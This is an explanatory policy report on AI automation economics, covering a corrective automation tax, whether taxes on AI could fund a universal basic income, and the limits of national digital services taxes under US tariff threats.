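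Suppose ten similar companies each employ 100 people at $40,000 a year, with one person per task. AI can do a task for $12,000, so replacing a worker saves s = $28,000. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on what these companies sell. Each layoff reduces the companies' combined sales by:

ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 × $40,000 = $14,000

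The companies share sales equally, so the one that lays off the worker loses only $1,400. The other nine lose $12,600 between them.

Companies do not replace everyone, because some tasks are harder to hand over to AI. In this example, the cost of adapting each further task rises steadily from zero for the easiest to k = $40,000 for the hardest. A company stops when that cost equals what it gains from replacing one more worker. With N companies, each automates this share of its tasks:

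company's choice = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = ($28,000 − $1,400) ÷ $40,000 = 66.5%

If the companies decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales:

best joint choice = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = ($28,000 − $14,000) ÷ $40,000 = 35%

Knowing about the problem does not help a company escape it. The table shows how much one company's annual profit would change, compared with a situation in which none of them automates:

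| | Other nine automate 35% | Other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This company automates 35% | +$245,000 | −$151,900 |
| This company automates 66.5% | +$443,450 | +$46,550 |

Whatever the others do, the company makes $198,450 more by automating 66.5 percent of its tasks. When all ten companies do this, each gains $46,550 instead of $245,000. A voluntary agreement would probably fail, because each member would profit from breaking it and could not easily see how much the others were automating. If only five of the ten agreed to act together and kept their word, those five would still automate 52.5 percent of their tasks.

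More competition makes the problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them, so it would stop automating at 35 percent.

### The corrective tax and its revenue

The corrective tax charges each company for the sales that its rivals lose:

tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N) = $14,000 × 0.9 = $12,600

The tax reduces the company's gain from replacing a worker from $26,600 to $14,000, before the cost of adapting the task. The company therefore automates 35 percent of its tasks instead of 66.5 percent. The tax more than doubles the cost of using AI, from $12,000 to $24,600 a task. By comparison, the recommended rates in the models that justify robot taxes on grounds of inequality are about 6 percent or less.

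The government collects $12,600 on each of 35 tasks, or $441,000 per company. That is about 11 percent of the company's old wage bill of $4 million. A forecast that ignored the tax's effect on behavior would predict $837,900, or 21 percent. Raising the rate would add little revenue, because revenue peaks at a tax of $13,300 per task, which brings in only $1,225 more per company.

Revenue would fall again if displaced workers found better jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using some of the money for retraining. If retraining helped laid-off workers recover 60 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, each layoff would remove only $8,000 in sales. The correct tax would fall to $7,200 per task, and revenue would fall to $360,000 even though companies would automate half of their tasks. If workers recovered all of their pay, the correct tax would be zero because layoffs would no longer reduce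 sales, and a UBI that depended on the tax would lose its funding.

Using the revenue for a UBI also weakens the claim that company owners would benefit. Each company makes more than it would without the tax if the government returns its $441,000 as a rebate that does not depend on how much it automates. If the money goes to households instead, and they spend half of it on these companies' products, each company gets back only about $220,000, and its owners make slightly less than they would without the tax.

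A government that mainly wants revenue should look for a tax that changes behavior as little as possible. In this model, a tax on profits does not change how much companies automate. If the government takes 25 percent of profit, the most profitable level of automation is still 66.5 percent, because owners keep 75 percent of profit at any level of automation. The tax does not correct excessive automation, but companies also gain nothing by automating less to reduce their tax bill. In practice, a tax on profits can discourage investment if it falls on the normal return on investment.

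### Why a basic income would not change the decision

In this model, a UBI does not change a company's incentive to automate, because people receive it whether or not they have jobs. If the UBI adds $200,000 to each company's sales, a company receives that money whether it replaces 35 workers or 66. Replacing one more worker still saves it $28,000 and costs it $1,400 in sales.

Unlike a UBI, wage insurance pays only people who have lost work, so it replaces some of the spending that each layoff removes. A UBI could even make the problem slightly worse by raising profits and attracting new companies. With 20 companies instead of 10, automation would rise from 66.5 percent to 68.25 percent.

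Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, replied in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the result was built in because the model defines a UBI as a fixed amount of extra spending. In his view, a basic income would help laid-off workers retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, and so recover more of their pay. He also expects people with secure incomes to buy more handmade goods and live entertainment, which would increase demand for human work. Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their finding does not cover every UBI design, and they describe a UBI as a complement to the tax.

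Part of Santens's criticism is correct within the model. If an automation tax paid for the UBI, the payment would grow with automation rather than stay fixed, because each automated task would add $12,600 to the fund. If recipients spent half of that on the companies' products, $6,300 of the $14,000 in lost sales would return. Companies would not automate less as a result, but each layoff would do less harm to other companies, so a lower tax would be enough.

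Santens's argument about retraining depends on a very large effect. To halve the excess automation in the example, laid-off workers would have to recover 65 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent. The UBI itself would not count toward that 65 percent, since workers would receive it whether or not they were laid off. Some people might also use the money to work less. Santens cites a study of Alaska's annual dividend that found no effect on overall employment, but that does not show that laid-off workers recovered more of their pay.

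Santens also disagrees about what the tax is for. He wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, and blames the harm on a system that ties people's incomes to their jobs. He would tax automation to pay for a dividend that grows as machines do more of the work.

A few months later, in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All...* (2026), Santens endorsed a corrective tax that companies could avoid by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices, or payments to the workers they displaced. He called the tax's revenue a side effect. If every company shared its gains, the tax would raise no money for a dividend.

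### Testing the model's assumptions

The case for a large tax depends on how much of their pay laid-off workers recover. The 30 percent in the example comes from Falk and Tsoukalas, who use it as an illustration, not an estimate. Most of the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found long-run earnings losses of 5 percent to 25 percent, which suggests workers eventually recover 75 percent to 95 percent of their pay. If they recovered 85 percent, each layoff would remove only $3,000 in sales. Companies would automate 69.25 percent of their tasks when 62.5 percent would be best for them jointly, and the correct tax would be $2,700. Workers would recover a smaller share in the period just after a layoff, or if AI reduced the demand for labor in most occupations at once.

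Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would help, which is true if the tax is too low but not if it is far too high. If workers recovered 85 percent of their pay and the government still charged $12,600, companies would automate only 37.75 percent of their tasks. Even if the government returned all the revenue to the companies, their joint loss compared with the best outcome would be about 13 times as large as with no tax.

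If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation rather than tax it. Falk and Tsoukalas say that building data centers and energy infrastructure could create some better-paid jobs, but they note that workers in past layoffs suffered large, lasting losses.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the companies' products. If they spent half of it that way, companies would automate about 64 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5 percent, still far above the best joint choice of 35 percent. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since wealthy owners save a larger share of their income than workers do. Dynan and colleagues likewise warn that a large shift of income to owners could leave total spending persistently too low. But the basic model covers only one industry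 and leaves out the central bank, which could cut interest rates to encourage spending.

A more serious weakness is how the model treats prices. In the basic version, companies produce the same amount however many workers they replace, so a fall in spending only lowers prices. Customers get the same goods for less money, but the model includes only the incomes of workers and owners, not what customers save. The 35 percent benchmark maximizes the companies' combined profit, so a cartel would choose it too. Customers who keep their jobs might be better off with more automation. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the benefits to consumers when AI also increases output.

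Other changes to the model leave the basic problem in place. If layoffs push down wages, companies have less reason to replace the remaining workers, but each still ignores most of the sales its rivals lose. More productive AI increases the excess automation because each company hopes to take customers from the others, but those gains cancel out when all of them automate.

If the trap operates on a large scale, profits should fall in competitive industries with mass layoffs. Falk and Tsoukalas say that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this to happen, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if people find new work quickly. They suggest looking for it first in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms.

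## Could taxes on AI pay for a universal income?

AI companies do not yet earn enough to fund a universal income at any tax rate. If the US government took every dollar that customers worldwide now spend on generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images and other content), it could pay each US resident less than $600 a year. AI could fund a full universal income only if it made the whole economy much larger and governments taxed the extra income everywhere, not just at AI companies.

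### The cost of paying everyone

The United States has about 342 million residents, so paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost $5.13 trillion. That nearly equals all federal spending apart from defense and interest on the debt, according to Dynan and colleagues. Even so, a single person with no other income would remain just under the poverty line. The average Social Security pension is more than one and a half times the payment.

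Smaller versions pay less, leave out children, or both. These estimates assume 270 million adults, 72 million children and a GDP of $32 trillion:

| Annual payment | Gross cost | Share of GDP | Single parent with two children receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 for every resident | $5.13 trillion | 16% | $45,000 |
| $15,000 for every adult | $4.05 trillion | 13% | $15,000 |
| $12,000 for every adult, $6,000 for every child | $3.67 trillion | 11% | $24,000 |
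| $12,000 for every adult | $3.24 trillion | 10% | $12,000 |

Leaving out children saves about $1.1 trillion at the higher payment level, but families with children would receive that much less. Even the cheapest version, $1,000 a month for adults only, costs nearly twice the $1.8 trillion that payroll taxes raise.

### Gross cost and net cost

Most people who received a UBI would also pay some of the taxes that funded it. Suppose five people each receive $12,000, and a 25 percent flat tax on earnings pays for it:

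| Earnings | Payment | Tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 | +$4,500 |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $62,000 | $12,000 | $15,500 | −$3,500 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $25,000 | −$13,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but the net cost is only $16,500, the amount that moves from the two highest earners to the two lowest. The break-even income is $12,000 ÷ 0.25 = $48,000. Anyone who earns less than $48,000 gains, and anyone who earns more loses.

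Net cost is the better measure of how much the policy redistributes. The $60,000 is not comparable to the cost of building roads or hiring teachers, because most of it returns to the people who paid it. But a low net cost does not mean low tax rates. All four workers, including the one who breaks even, lose 25 cents of every extra dollar they earn. If they responded by earning 5 percent less in total, the tax would raise only $57,000, and the rate would have to rise to 26.3 percent to raise the full $60,000.

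The example is close to the American case. US wages and salaries total a little over $13 trillion a year, so a 25 percent tax on them would raise roughly enough to pay every adult $12,000 a year. A single worker who earns $100,000 now keeps about 70 cents of the next dollar after federal income and payroll taxes. Adding the new tax would reduce that to about 45 cents.

An AI tax is attractive partly because it seems to avoid this problem. If AI companies paid for the UBI and everyone's other taxes stayed the same, all five people would be $12,000 better off. But the AI tax would have to raise the gross cost of $60,000, since the recipients would pay none of it back. Supporters therefore cannot use the low net cost to show that the tax would raise enough.

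A negative income tax could reduce the bill to the net cost, which is $16,500 in the example, but the payment would no longer go to everyone. If the same proportion held for the whole country, the $3.24 trillion version would cost about $890 billion. The true figure depends on how incomes are distributed.

### A 3 percent tax on AI sales

In a 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model should go to the government and be "redistributed in some way". According to the article, this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected.

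Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, the tax on Amodei's own company would raise:

1. $17 billion × 4 = $68 billion of revenue a year
2. $68 billion × 3% = $2.04 billion of tax
3. $2.04 billion ÷ 342 million residents = about $6 each

OpenAI would add about $4 per person. Its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. By the end of November, its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

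The research firm Exponential View estimates that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year (cited in You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The table applies several tax rates to that figure. The results overstate what a US tax could raise, because the figure includes sales to customers in other countries and the calculation assumes that nobody avoids the tax or buys less AI.

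| Tax on AI sales | Revenue today | Per US resident | Sales needed to raise $5.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $6 billion | $18 | $170 trillion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $58 | $51 trillion |
| 25% | $50 billion | $146 | $20 trillion |
| 50% | $100 billion | $292 | $10 trillion |
| 100% | $200 billion | $585 | $5.1 trillion |

At 3 percent, the tax would fund an income of $15,000 a year for about ten hours. At 10 percent, it would fund that income for a day and a half. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay the 10 percent rate on its use of tokens, according to Osmonbekov. Taking all the revenue would fund the income for two weeks and leave the companies with nothing to pay for their computers or staff.

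Andrew Yang wrote that a 3 percent tax "could raise billions very quickly", which is correct, but raising trillions is much harder. Raising $1 trillion in a single year would require sales of $33 trillion, slightly more than US GDP. Raising it over a decade would require average sales of $3.3 trillion a year, about 17 times the present level.

Taxing every company in the supply chain would raise more. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for the coding tool Cursor. About $60 goes to a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which pays about $30 of it to a cloud company. The three companies' sales add up to $190, so a 3 percent tax on all three would collect $5.70, nearly twice as much as a tax on the final sale alone. If the whole market worked this way, the tax would raise about $11 billion, or $33 per resident.

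### What if AI sales keep tripling?

Today's revenue may be a poor guide because AI sales are growing fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. You and Bye calculate that if it continued to triple every year, it would equal the size of the present world economy in about six years. They call this naive and say it is not a reasonable forecast.

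If the whole AI market tripled each year from $200 billion, its sales would reach the $170 trillion needed for a 3 percent tax to pay for a universal income in a little over six years. A 25 percent tax would raise enough about two years sooner. A higher rate saves little time if growth is that fast, and it cannot make up for slow growth.

AI companies' revenue growth is already showing signs of slowing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, compared with 144 percent in the second. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. OpenAI's annual rate of sales, however, did not change between the end of September and the end of November. Price cuts also reduce the tax base. Lower prices and discounts cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, even as customers used its models more.

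### Profits and data centers

A tax on AI companies' profits would raise even less at the moment. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

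Anthropic makes a profit on an adjusted basis, which leaves out stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. That profit was 15 percent of revenue, or about $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. A 50 percent tax on it would raise $5 billion a year, or $15 per US resident. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so rapid sales growth may not produce large taxable profits for some time.

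Spending on AI infrastructure is nearly six times what customers spend on generative AI, which makes it a larger tax base. It averages 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than spending on railroads, highways or electrification did, according to a chart in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026). That is about $1.15 trillion in a $32 trillion economy. A 10 percent tax would raise $115 billion, or about $340 per resident, if companies did not respond by building less.

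But much of this spending depends on investors who expect profits later, and Peck notes that it far exceeds the income from AI so far. A tax on construction would fall on companies before they had earned the expected profits, and its revenue would drop when the building boom ended. That drop would be a serious problem for a UBI, which has to be paid every month. The tax on data centers' electricity use proposed in Congress would be steadier, but it is expected to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 per resident.

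### Taxing the gains elsewhere in the economy

AI companies' sales could remain small compared with the income AI creates for their customers. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns $40,000 with an AI service that costs $12,000. A 3 percent tax on the AI company's sale raises $360. The customer saves $28,000, and if all of that becomes profit, the 21 percent corporate tax raises $5,880.

Together the two taxes bring in $6,240. But the government loses the $6,120 in payroll taxes on the worker's wages, as well as the worker's income tax. Unless the worker finds another job, little or nothing is left for a UBI. If competition forces the customer to pass on the savings in lower prices, there is no extra profit to tax. Consumers gain instead, and the government would have to tax their spending.

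This is why Amodei's more recent proposals go beyond token taxes. In his 2026 essay, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, he argues that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". Whether that tax base would be large enough depends on how fast the economy grows.

The next table shows what share of AI's extra income the government would need in order to pay every resident $15,000. The calculations apply each forecast to today's $32 trillion economy and assume the payment rises as fast as GDP would have without AI.

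| Forecast | Extra GDP due to AI | Value at today's scale | Tax needed on the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton, by 2035 | 1.5% | $0.5 trillion | More than 100% |
| Dynan and colleagues' permanent job loss scenario, after 10 years | 9% | $2.9 trillion | More than 100% |
| Same scenario, after 20 years | 21% | $6.7 trillion | 76% |
| Same scenario, after 30 years | 35% | $11.2 trillion | 46% |
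| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, after 10 years | 113% | $36 trillion | 14% |

The lowest forecast comes from Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses limited early data. Its very preliminary estimate is that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over ten years. Spending all of that on a UBI instead would give each resident about $117 a year.

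The highest forecast is based on a future that Amodei described to Axios, in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. Tax rates that many countries already charge would then be enough to fund a universal income. Much of the disagreement over whether AI can pay for a UBI is therefore about growth. People who expect growth close to Penn Wharton's forecast can reach the opposite answer from those who expect growth close to Amodei's, even if both groups calculate correctly.

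The permanent job loss scenario falls between them. AI displaces workers gradually over the 30 years, but after ten years even a 100 percent tax on the extra income would not pay for the UBI. At the 15 percent tax rate that Dynan and colleagues assume, the government would collect about $1.7 trillion after 30 years, at today's scale, or $4,900 per resident. Their debt projections already count that revenue, and debt still reaches 126 percent of GDP. A government that spent the money on a UBI would have to borrow more or raise other taxes.

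Getting to 46 percent would require much higher taxes on capital. Doubling what the government collects in corporate tax would add $404 billion, or about $1,180 per resident, if companies did not change their behavior. Dynan and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Zachary Liscow, who estimates that existing taxes reach about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent of people. Liscow would raise the top income tax and corporate tax rates and end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on past capital gains. These changes would not require defining AI. But higher taxes on capital reduce saving and investment, so the economy would grow more slowly than the table assumes.

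### How capable would AI have to be?

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Aran Nayebi calculated how productive AI would need to be before taxes on the income it generates could fund a payment of 11 percent of GDP. In 2024, that would have been enough to pay every adult $12,000 a year.

In the model, some tasks need people and others use machines or software. AI makes the automated tasks more productive, which increases the share of national income that goes to the owners of the machines. The government takes part of that income. In slightly simplified notation, the required productivity is:

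γ = [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × R)]^σ

The terms and their main US values are:

- **γ** is the productivity of AI on tasks that machines can do, compared with automation before AI.
- **b** is the cost of the payment as a share of GDP, 0.11.
- **Θ** is the share of AI income that the government captures, 0.145. This is an estimate of the effective federal corporate tax rate.
- **c** is the share of AI income that goes to operating and compliance costs, 0.60. Nayebi based it on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs.
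- **R** is the share of GDP that would go to the owners of automated capital if γ were 1. Nayebi's other inputs, including an assumption that machines can do 42 percent of tasks, make it about 0.141.
- **σ** measures how easily the economy can substitute automated tasks for human ones, 0.66.

The calculation has three steps:

1. After costs, 40 cents of each dollar of AI income remains, and the government takes 14.5 percent of that, or 5.8 cents. To fund the payment, AI income must equal 0.11 ÷ 0.058 = 1.90 times GDP.
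2. Without any gain from AI, owners would receive 0.141 times GDP. Their share must therefore increase by a factor of 1.90 ÷ 0.141, or about 13.5.
3. In the model, owners' share of income rises faster than productivity. A productivity gain of 13.5^0.66, or about 5.6 times, is enough.

If the government captured a third of AI income instead of 14.5 percent, AI would need to be only about 3.2 times as productive, rather than 5.6 times. Going from a third to full public ownership would lower the requirement by less, from 3.2 to about 1.6. Nayebi concludes that a moderate increase in the public share can substitute for a large improvement in AI.

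The result also depends on costs and on the share of tasks machines can do. If costs are between 50 and 75 percent of AI income, the requirement at today's public share ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 times. If machines could do 84 percent of tasks instead of 42 percent, the requirement would fall by half, to 2.8 times. These figures do not correspond to scores on AI tests, because γ measures economic output across all automatable tasks. Nayebi does not predict when AI will reach the threshold.

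### An impossible result

The first step of the calculation has a serious problem. AI income cannot be 1.90 times GDP, because it is part of GDP. Even if machines earned all the income in the country, a government that received 5.8 cents of each dollar would collect 5.8 percent of GDP, about half the cost of the payment. No improvement in AI could make up the difference. The table repeats the calculation for the other public shares that Nayebi considers, which come mostly from national corporate tax rates:

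| Public share of AI income | Required AI productivity | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 17% (Singapore) | 5.0 times | 162% |
| 20.6% (Sweden) | 4.4 times | 133% |
| 22% (Norway) | 4.2 times | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 3.5 times | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |

Under Nayebi's cost assumption, the public share must be at least 27.5 percent to fund the payment, however much AI improves. The US, Singaporean, Swedish and Norwegian rates are all lower than that. The case for raising the public share is therefore stronger than Nayebi's thresholds suggest.

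But the cost assumption is probably too pessimistic. Much of the 60 percent goes to chip makers, data center owners and electricity companies, whose profits the government can also tax. If the public share applied to all AI income with no deduction for costs, the US requirement would fall from 5.6 to about 3.0 times, and owners would need to receive 76 percent of GDP. That is possible, but it would leave workers with less than a quarter of all income.

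A smaller payment is much easier to fund. If the payment costs 5 percent of GDP, or about $5,500 per adult in 2024, Nayebi's requirement is 3.3 times at today's public share. At a public share of one third, it is 1.9 times, and AI income would need to be 38 percent of GDP. Economic growth could also make a payment easier to fund. If GDP doubled and the payment stayed at $12,000 per adult, its cost would fall from 11 percent of GDP to 5.5 percent, though recipients would fall further behind everyone else.

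Nayebi's model leaves out several responses that could reduce revenue. Companies could move profits to other countries, invest less or, if the tax made AI more expensive to use, automate less. The model also leaves out new kinds of work that might emerge, which could reduce the need for a payment. It assumes the whole public share of capital income would go to the UBI, although corporate taxes already help pay for other programs.

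The largest omission is the effect on wage taxes. At the 3.2 threshold, owners receive 83 percent of GDP and workers 17 percent. US payroll taxes now raise about 5.6 percent of GDP. If workers currently receive 60 percent of GDP and payroll taxes fell in proportion to that share, the government would lose revenue equal to about 4 percent of GDP. It would have to replace that revenue and much of the income tax that workers now pay, and also raise 11 percent of GDP for the UBI.

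## Can one country tax AI on its own?

A country can tax what its own residents and companies spend on AI, wherever the AI company is based. The profit on those sales is much harder to tax because the company can book it in another country. The bigger obstacle so far has been US tariff threats, which have led several governments to drop or reconsider similar taxes on search engines and social media.

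### One payment, three countries

Suppose a British insurer spends £1.2 million a year on 40 call center agents. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, puts the tax on employing someone in rich countries at about a third of the cost, so these jobs bring in about £400,000. The insurer then replaces the agents with an AI service from an American company for £1 million a year. With illustrative figures, the money could take this route:

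1. The insurer pays £1 million to the AI company's Irish subsidiary and deducts it as a business cost, as it did with the wages. Its costs have fallen by £200,000, so at a 25 percent rate it pays £50,000 more in British corporation tax.
2. The Irish subsidiary spends £600,000 on computing and support. It pays a £350,000 license fee to another subsidiary, which owns the rights to the AI model, and reports the remaining £50,000 as profit in Ireland.
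3. The subsidiary that owns the model is in a country with a 10 percent tax rate. If it has no costs to deduct, it owes £35,000 there. Britain would have charged £87,500 on the same profit.

The £1 million appears on a British tax return only as the insurer's expense. Britain gains £50,000 and loses £400,000, unless the agents find other work. The first step is already normal practice, since British customers of a company such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent, according to Wossnig.

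Moving profit to a low-tax country in this way is called profit shifting. Tax rules generally require subsidiaries to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. But AI companies rarely sell full rights to their best models to outsiders, so tax inspectors have few market prices to compare with the license fee. If the fee rose by £40,000, the profit reported in Ireland would fall from £50,000 to £10,000, even though the service and the price the insurer paid stayed the same.

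### Where to charge the tax

A government can charge an AI tax where the company is based, where its data centers stand, or where its customers are.

| Where the tax applies | Example | Ways to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's home | Tax on a developer's worldwide revenue | Move the company or its model rights; customers switch to foreign AI |
| The data center | Electricity tax | Build the next data center abroad |
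| The customer | Tax on AI sales to residents | Buy through a foreign office; run a downloaded model |

Much of a data center's value can move to another country, even though the building can't. Wossnig notes that the most advanced chips become obsolete in about two to three years, so an owner soon has to decide where to install the next set. The insurer would hardly notice if its chatbot's answers came from Oregon instead of London.

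A 3 percent tax based on the customer's location would raise £30,000 from the insurer's £1 million payment in either case. The insurer would have more ways to avoid the tax than a household would. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, or move the whole call center abroad and buy the AI there.

Britain could also try a withholding tax, which the payer deducts from a payment before sending it abroad. In the example, though, the license fee is paid from Ireland, so British law would have to treat part of the insurer's payment as a license fee. Even then, tax treaties commonly cap withholding on such fees at rates from the low single digits to the mid-teens.

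### A simulation of a country that imports its AI

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simulated economy to compare these taxes. It has 2,000 households and runs for 600 periods, during which machines gradually take over most tasks. Robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI works alongside people in office jobs. The main version resembles Britain, with the AI owned abroad.

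The robots earn only an ordinary return, because competitors can build more of them. The AI's owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value produced in the office half of the economy. This markup is economic rent, and it leaves the country as a tax-deductible license fee worth about 13 percent of national output every year. The table shows the results once the economy has largely automated:

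| Tax added | Revenue, share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding on license fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot and AI revenue taxes together | 5.2% | 48% |

The revenue column includes ordinary corporate tax, which raises almost nothing because companies deduct the license fees and competition removes the other profits from machines. A robot tax raises money because a robot has to be in the country to work there, even if its owner is abroad. Foreign ownership rises because the AI's owner uses the license fees to buy shares in the country's businesses.

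The contrast between AI and robots comes largely from how the model separates them. Robots also run on software, and a foreign company could charge a markup for that too. When Wossnig gave robot software the same markup as AI, the rent going abroad roughly doubled to a quarter of output, and a tax on robot hardware did not capture the added rent. It is therefore more useful to distinguish machines, which many companies can make, from the rights to software that few companies own.

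The different tax rates also make the robot tax look weaker than it is. It raises 1.5 percent of output at a 15 percent rate, so income from robots is about 10 percent of output, not far below the AI owner's 13 percent. At the 30 percent rate applied to license fees, a robot tax would raise about 3 percent of output if nobody changed their behavior in response. But because it would fall on ordinary returns, it would discourage companies from buying robots. The AI revenue tax raises more at a lower rate because it covers income worth about 37 percent of output. The license fee is only about a third of that income.

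The AI revenue tax and the withholding tax by definition do not depend on where the AI servers are, so moving most of the servers abroad does not reduce revenue from either tax. The owner can still reduce its tax bill by booking the income elsewhere. In a version with all the taxes in place, the country's revenue falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output when the owner is more mobile.

The ownership figures are the least certain. They are based on the assumption that the AI's owner reinvests all its license fees in the country. If the owner spent them all on the country's exports instead, it would end up owning none of the capital, though less investment would leave output about a quarter lower. The rent is also a forecast, because the leading AI companies still mostly lose money. If free open-weight models force prices down, the license fees and the revenue from taxing them will shrink.

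Even in this heavily automated economy, the taxes on robots and AI revenue together raise, as a share of output, only about half the cost of paying every American adult $12,000 a year.

### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

Digital services taxes are the closest existing example of a tax on foreign technology companies. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains that they apply to revenue from local users, even if the company has no office in the country.

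| Place | Rate | Main targets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | Advertising and other digital services | In force since 2019 |
| Austria | 5% | Advertising | In force since 2020 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | Search engines, social media, marketplaces | In force since 2020 |
| Denmark | 2% | Streaming video | In force since 2024 |
| Canada | 3% | Marketplaces, advertising, social media, user data | Abandoned in 2025 |
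| European Union | 3% | Advertising, marketplaces and similar services, user data | Proposed |

None of these categories clearly covers the insurer's AI bill or a household's chatbot subscription. In September 2026, campaign groups asked the British government to extend its tax to AI companies in the letter *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (Tax Justice UK, 2026).

The taxes raise modest sums. Britain's brought in about £800 million in the 2024–25 tax year, or £12 per resident. An EU-wide tax might raise up to €25 billion a year, according to Euronews' *EU-wide digital levy might generate up to €25bn annually* (2026), but that is at most about €55 per resident, and the money would go to the EU budget.

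The United States objects that the taxes single out its companies. After investigating several countries' taxes, it prepared 25 percent tariffs on some of those countries, then suspended them during international tax talks. In 2021, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom agreed to withdraw their taxes, and the United States dropped the tariffs, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The international deal that was supposed to replace the taxes then stalled, and the countries kept their taxes.

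Canada gave in much faster. Companies' first payments were due by June 30, 2025. On June 27, President Trump announced that he was ending trade talks because of the tax, and two days later Canada said it would repeal it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Canada's Digital Services Tax Act* (2025).

In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him saying the tariff would override existing trade deals. His legal power to do this is unclear. The Supreme Court struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. An investigation under Section 301, the trade law behind the earlier cases, could lead to a longer-lasting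 tariff.

The tariff threat still led Britain to signal in August that it might reconsider its digital services tax, as Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Britain sold about £60 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, roughly 75 times what the tax raises, so even a small risk of a tariff on all those goods could outweigh the revenue from the tax.

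The EU is trying to go ahead anyway. A draft budget in November proposed a 3 percent tax on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in digital revenue in the EU (Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the idea had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)). But the summit that discussed it ended without a budget deal (Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026)).

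In October, EU officials had considered charging very large companies in every industry instead, which would have raised money from American technology companies without singling them out. That plan would have needed the consent of all 27 members, according to *避免激怒白宫，欧盟出招* (冯, 2026).

### Countries with layoffs but no AI company

A country with no large AI company can still tax its residents' spending on AI, the profits of local businesses that use it, and robots within its borders. The amounts may be small. If customers in a country of 50 million people spent $1 billion a year on AI, a 3 percent tax would raise $30 million, or 60 cents per person.

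Some countries could lose jobs to AI without collecting any tax from it. Suppose an American bank replaces 100 agents at a call center in Manila with an AI service from a California company, running in a Texas data center. The AI company, the data center and the customer are all in the United States, but the layoffs are in the Philippines. The Philippine government would collect nothing from an AI tax based on any of those three locations.

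In Growiec and colleagues' model of AI and inequality, income that goes to foreign AI owners affects inequality within a country in the same way as income that goes to autonomous AI systems, because residents receive neither. A UBI funded from the income that stays in the country would miss much of the gain from automation.

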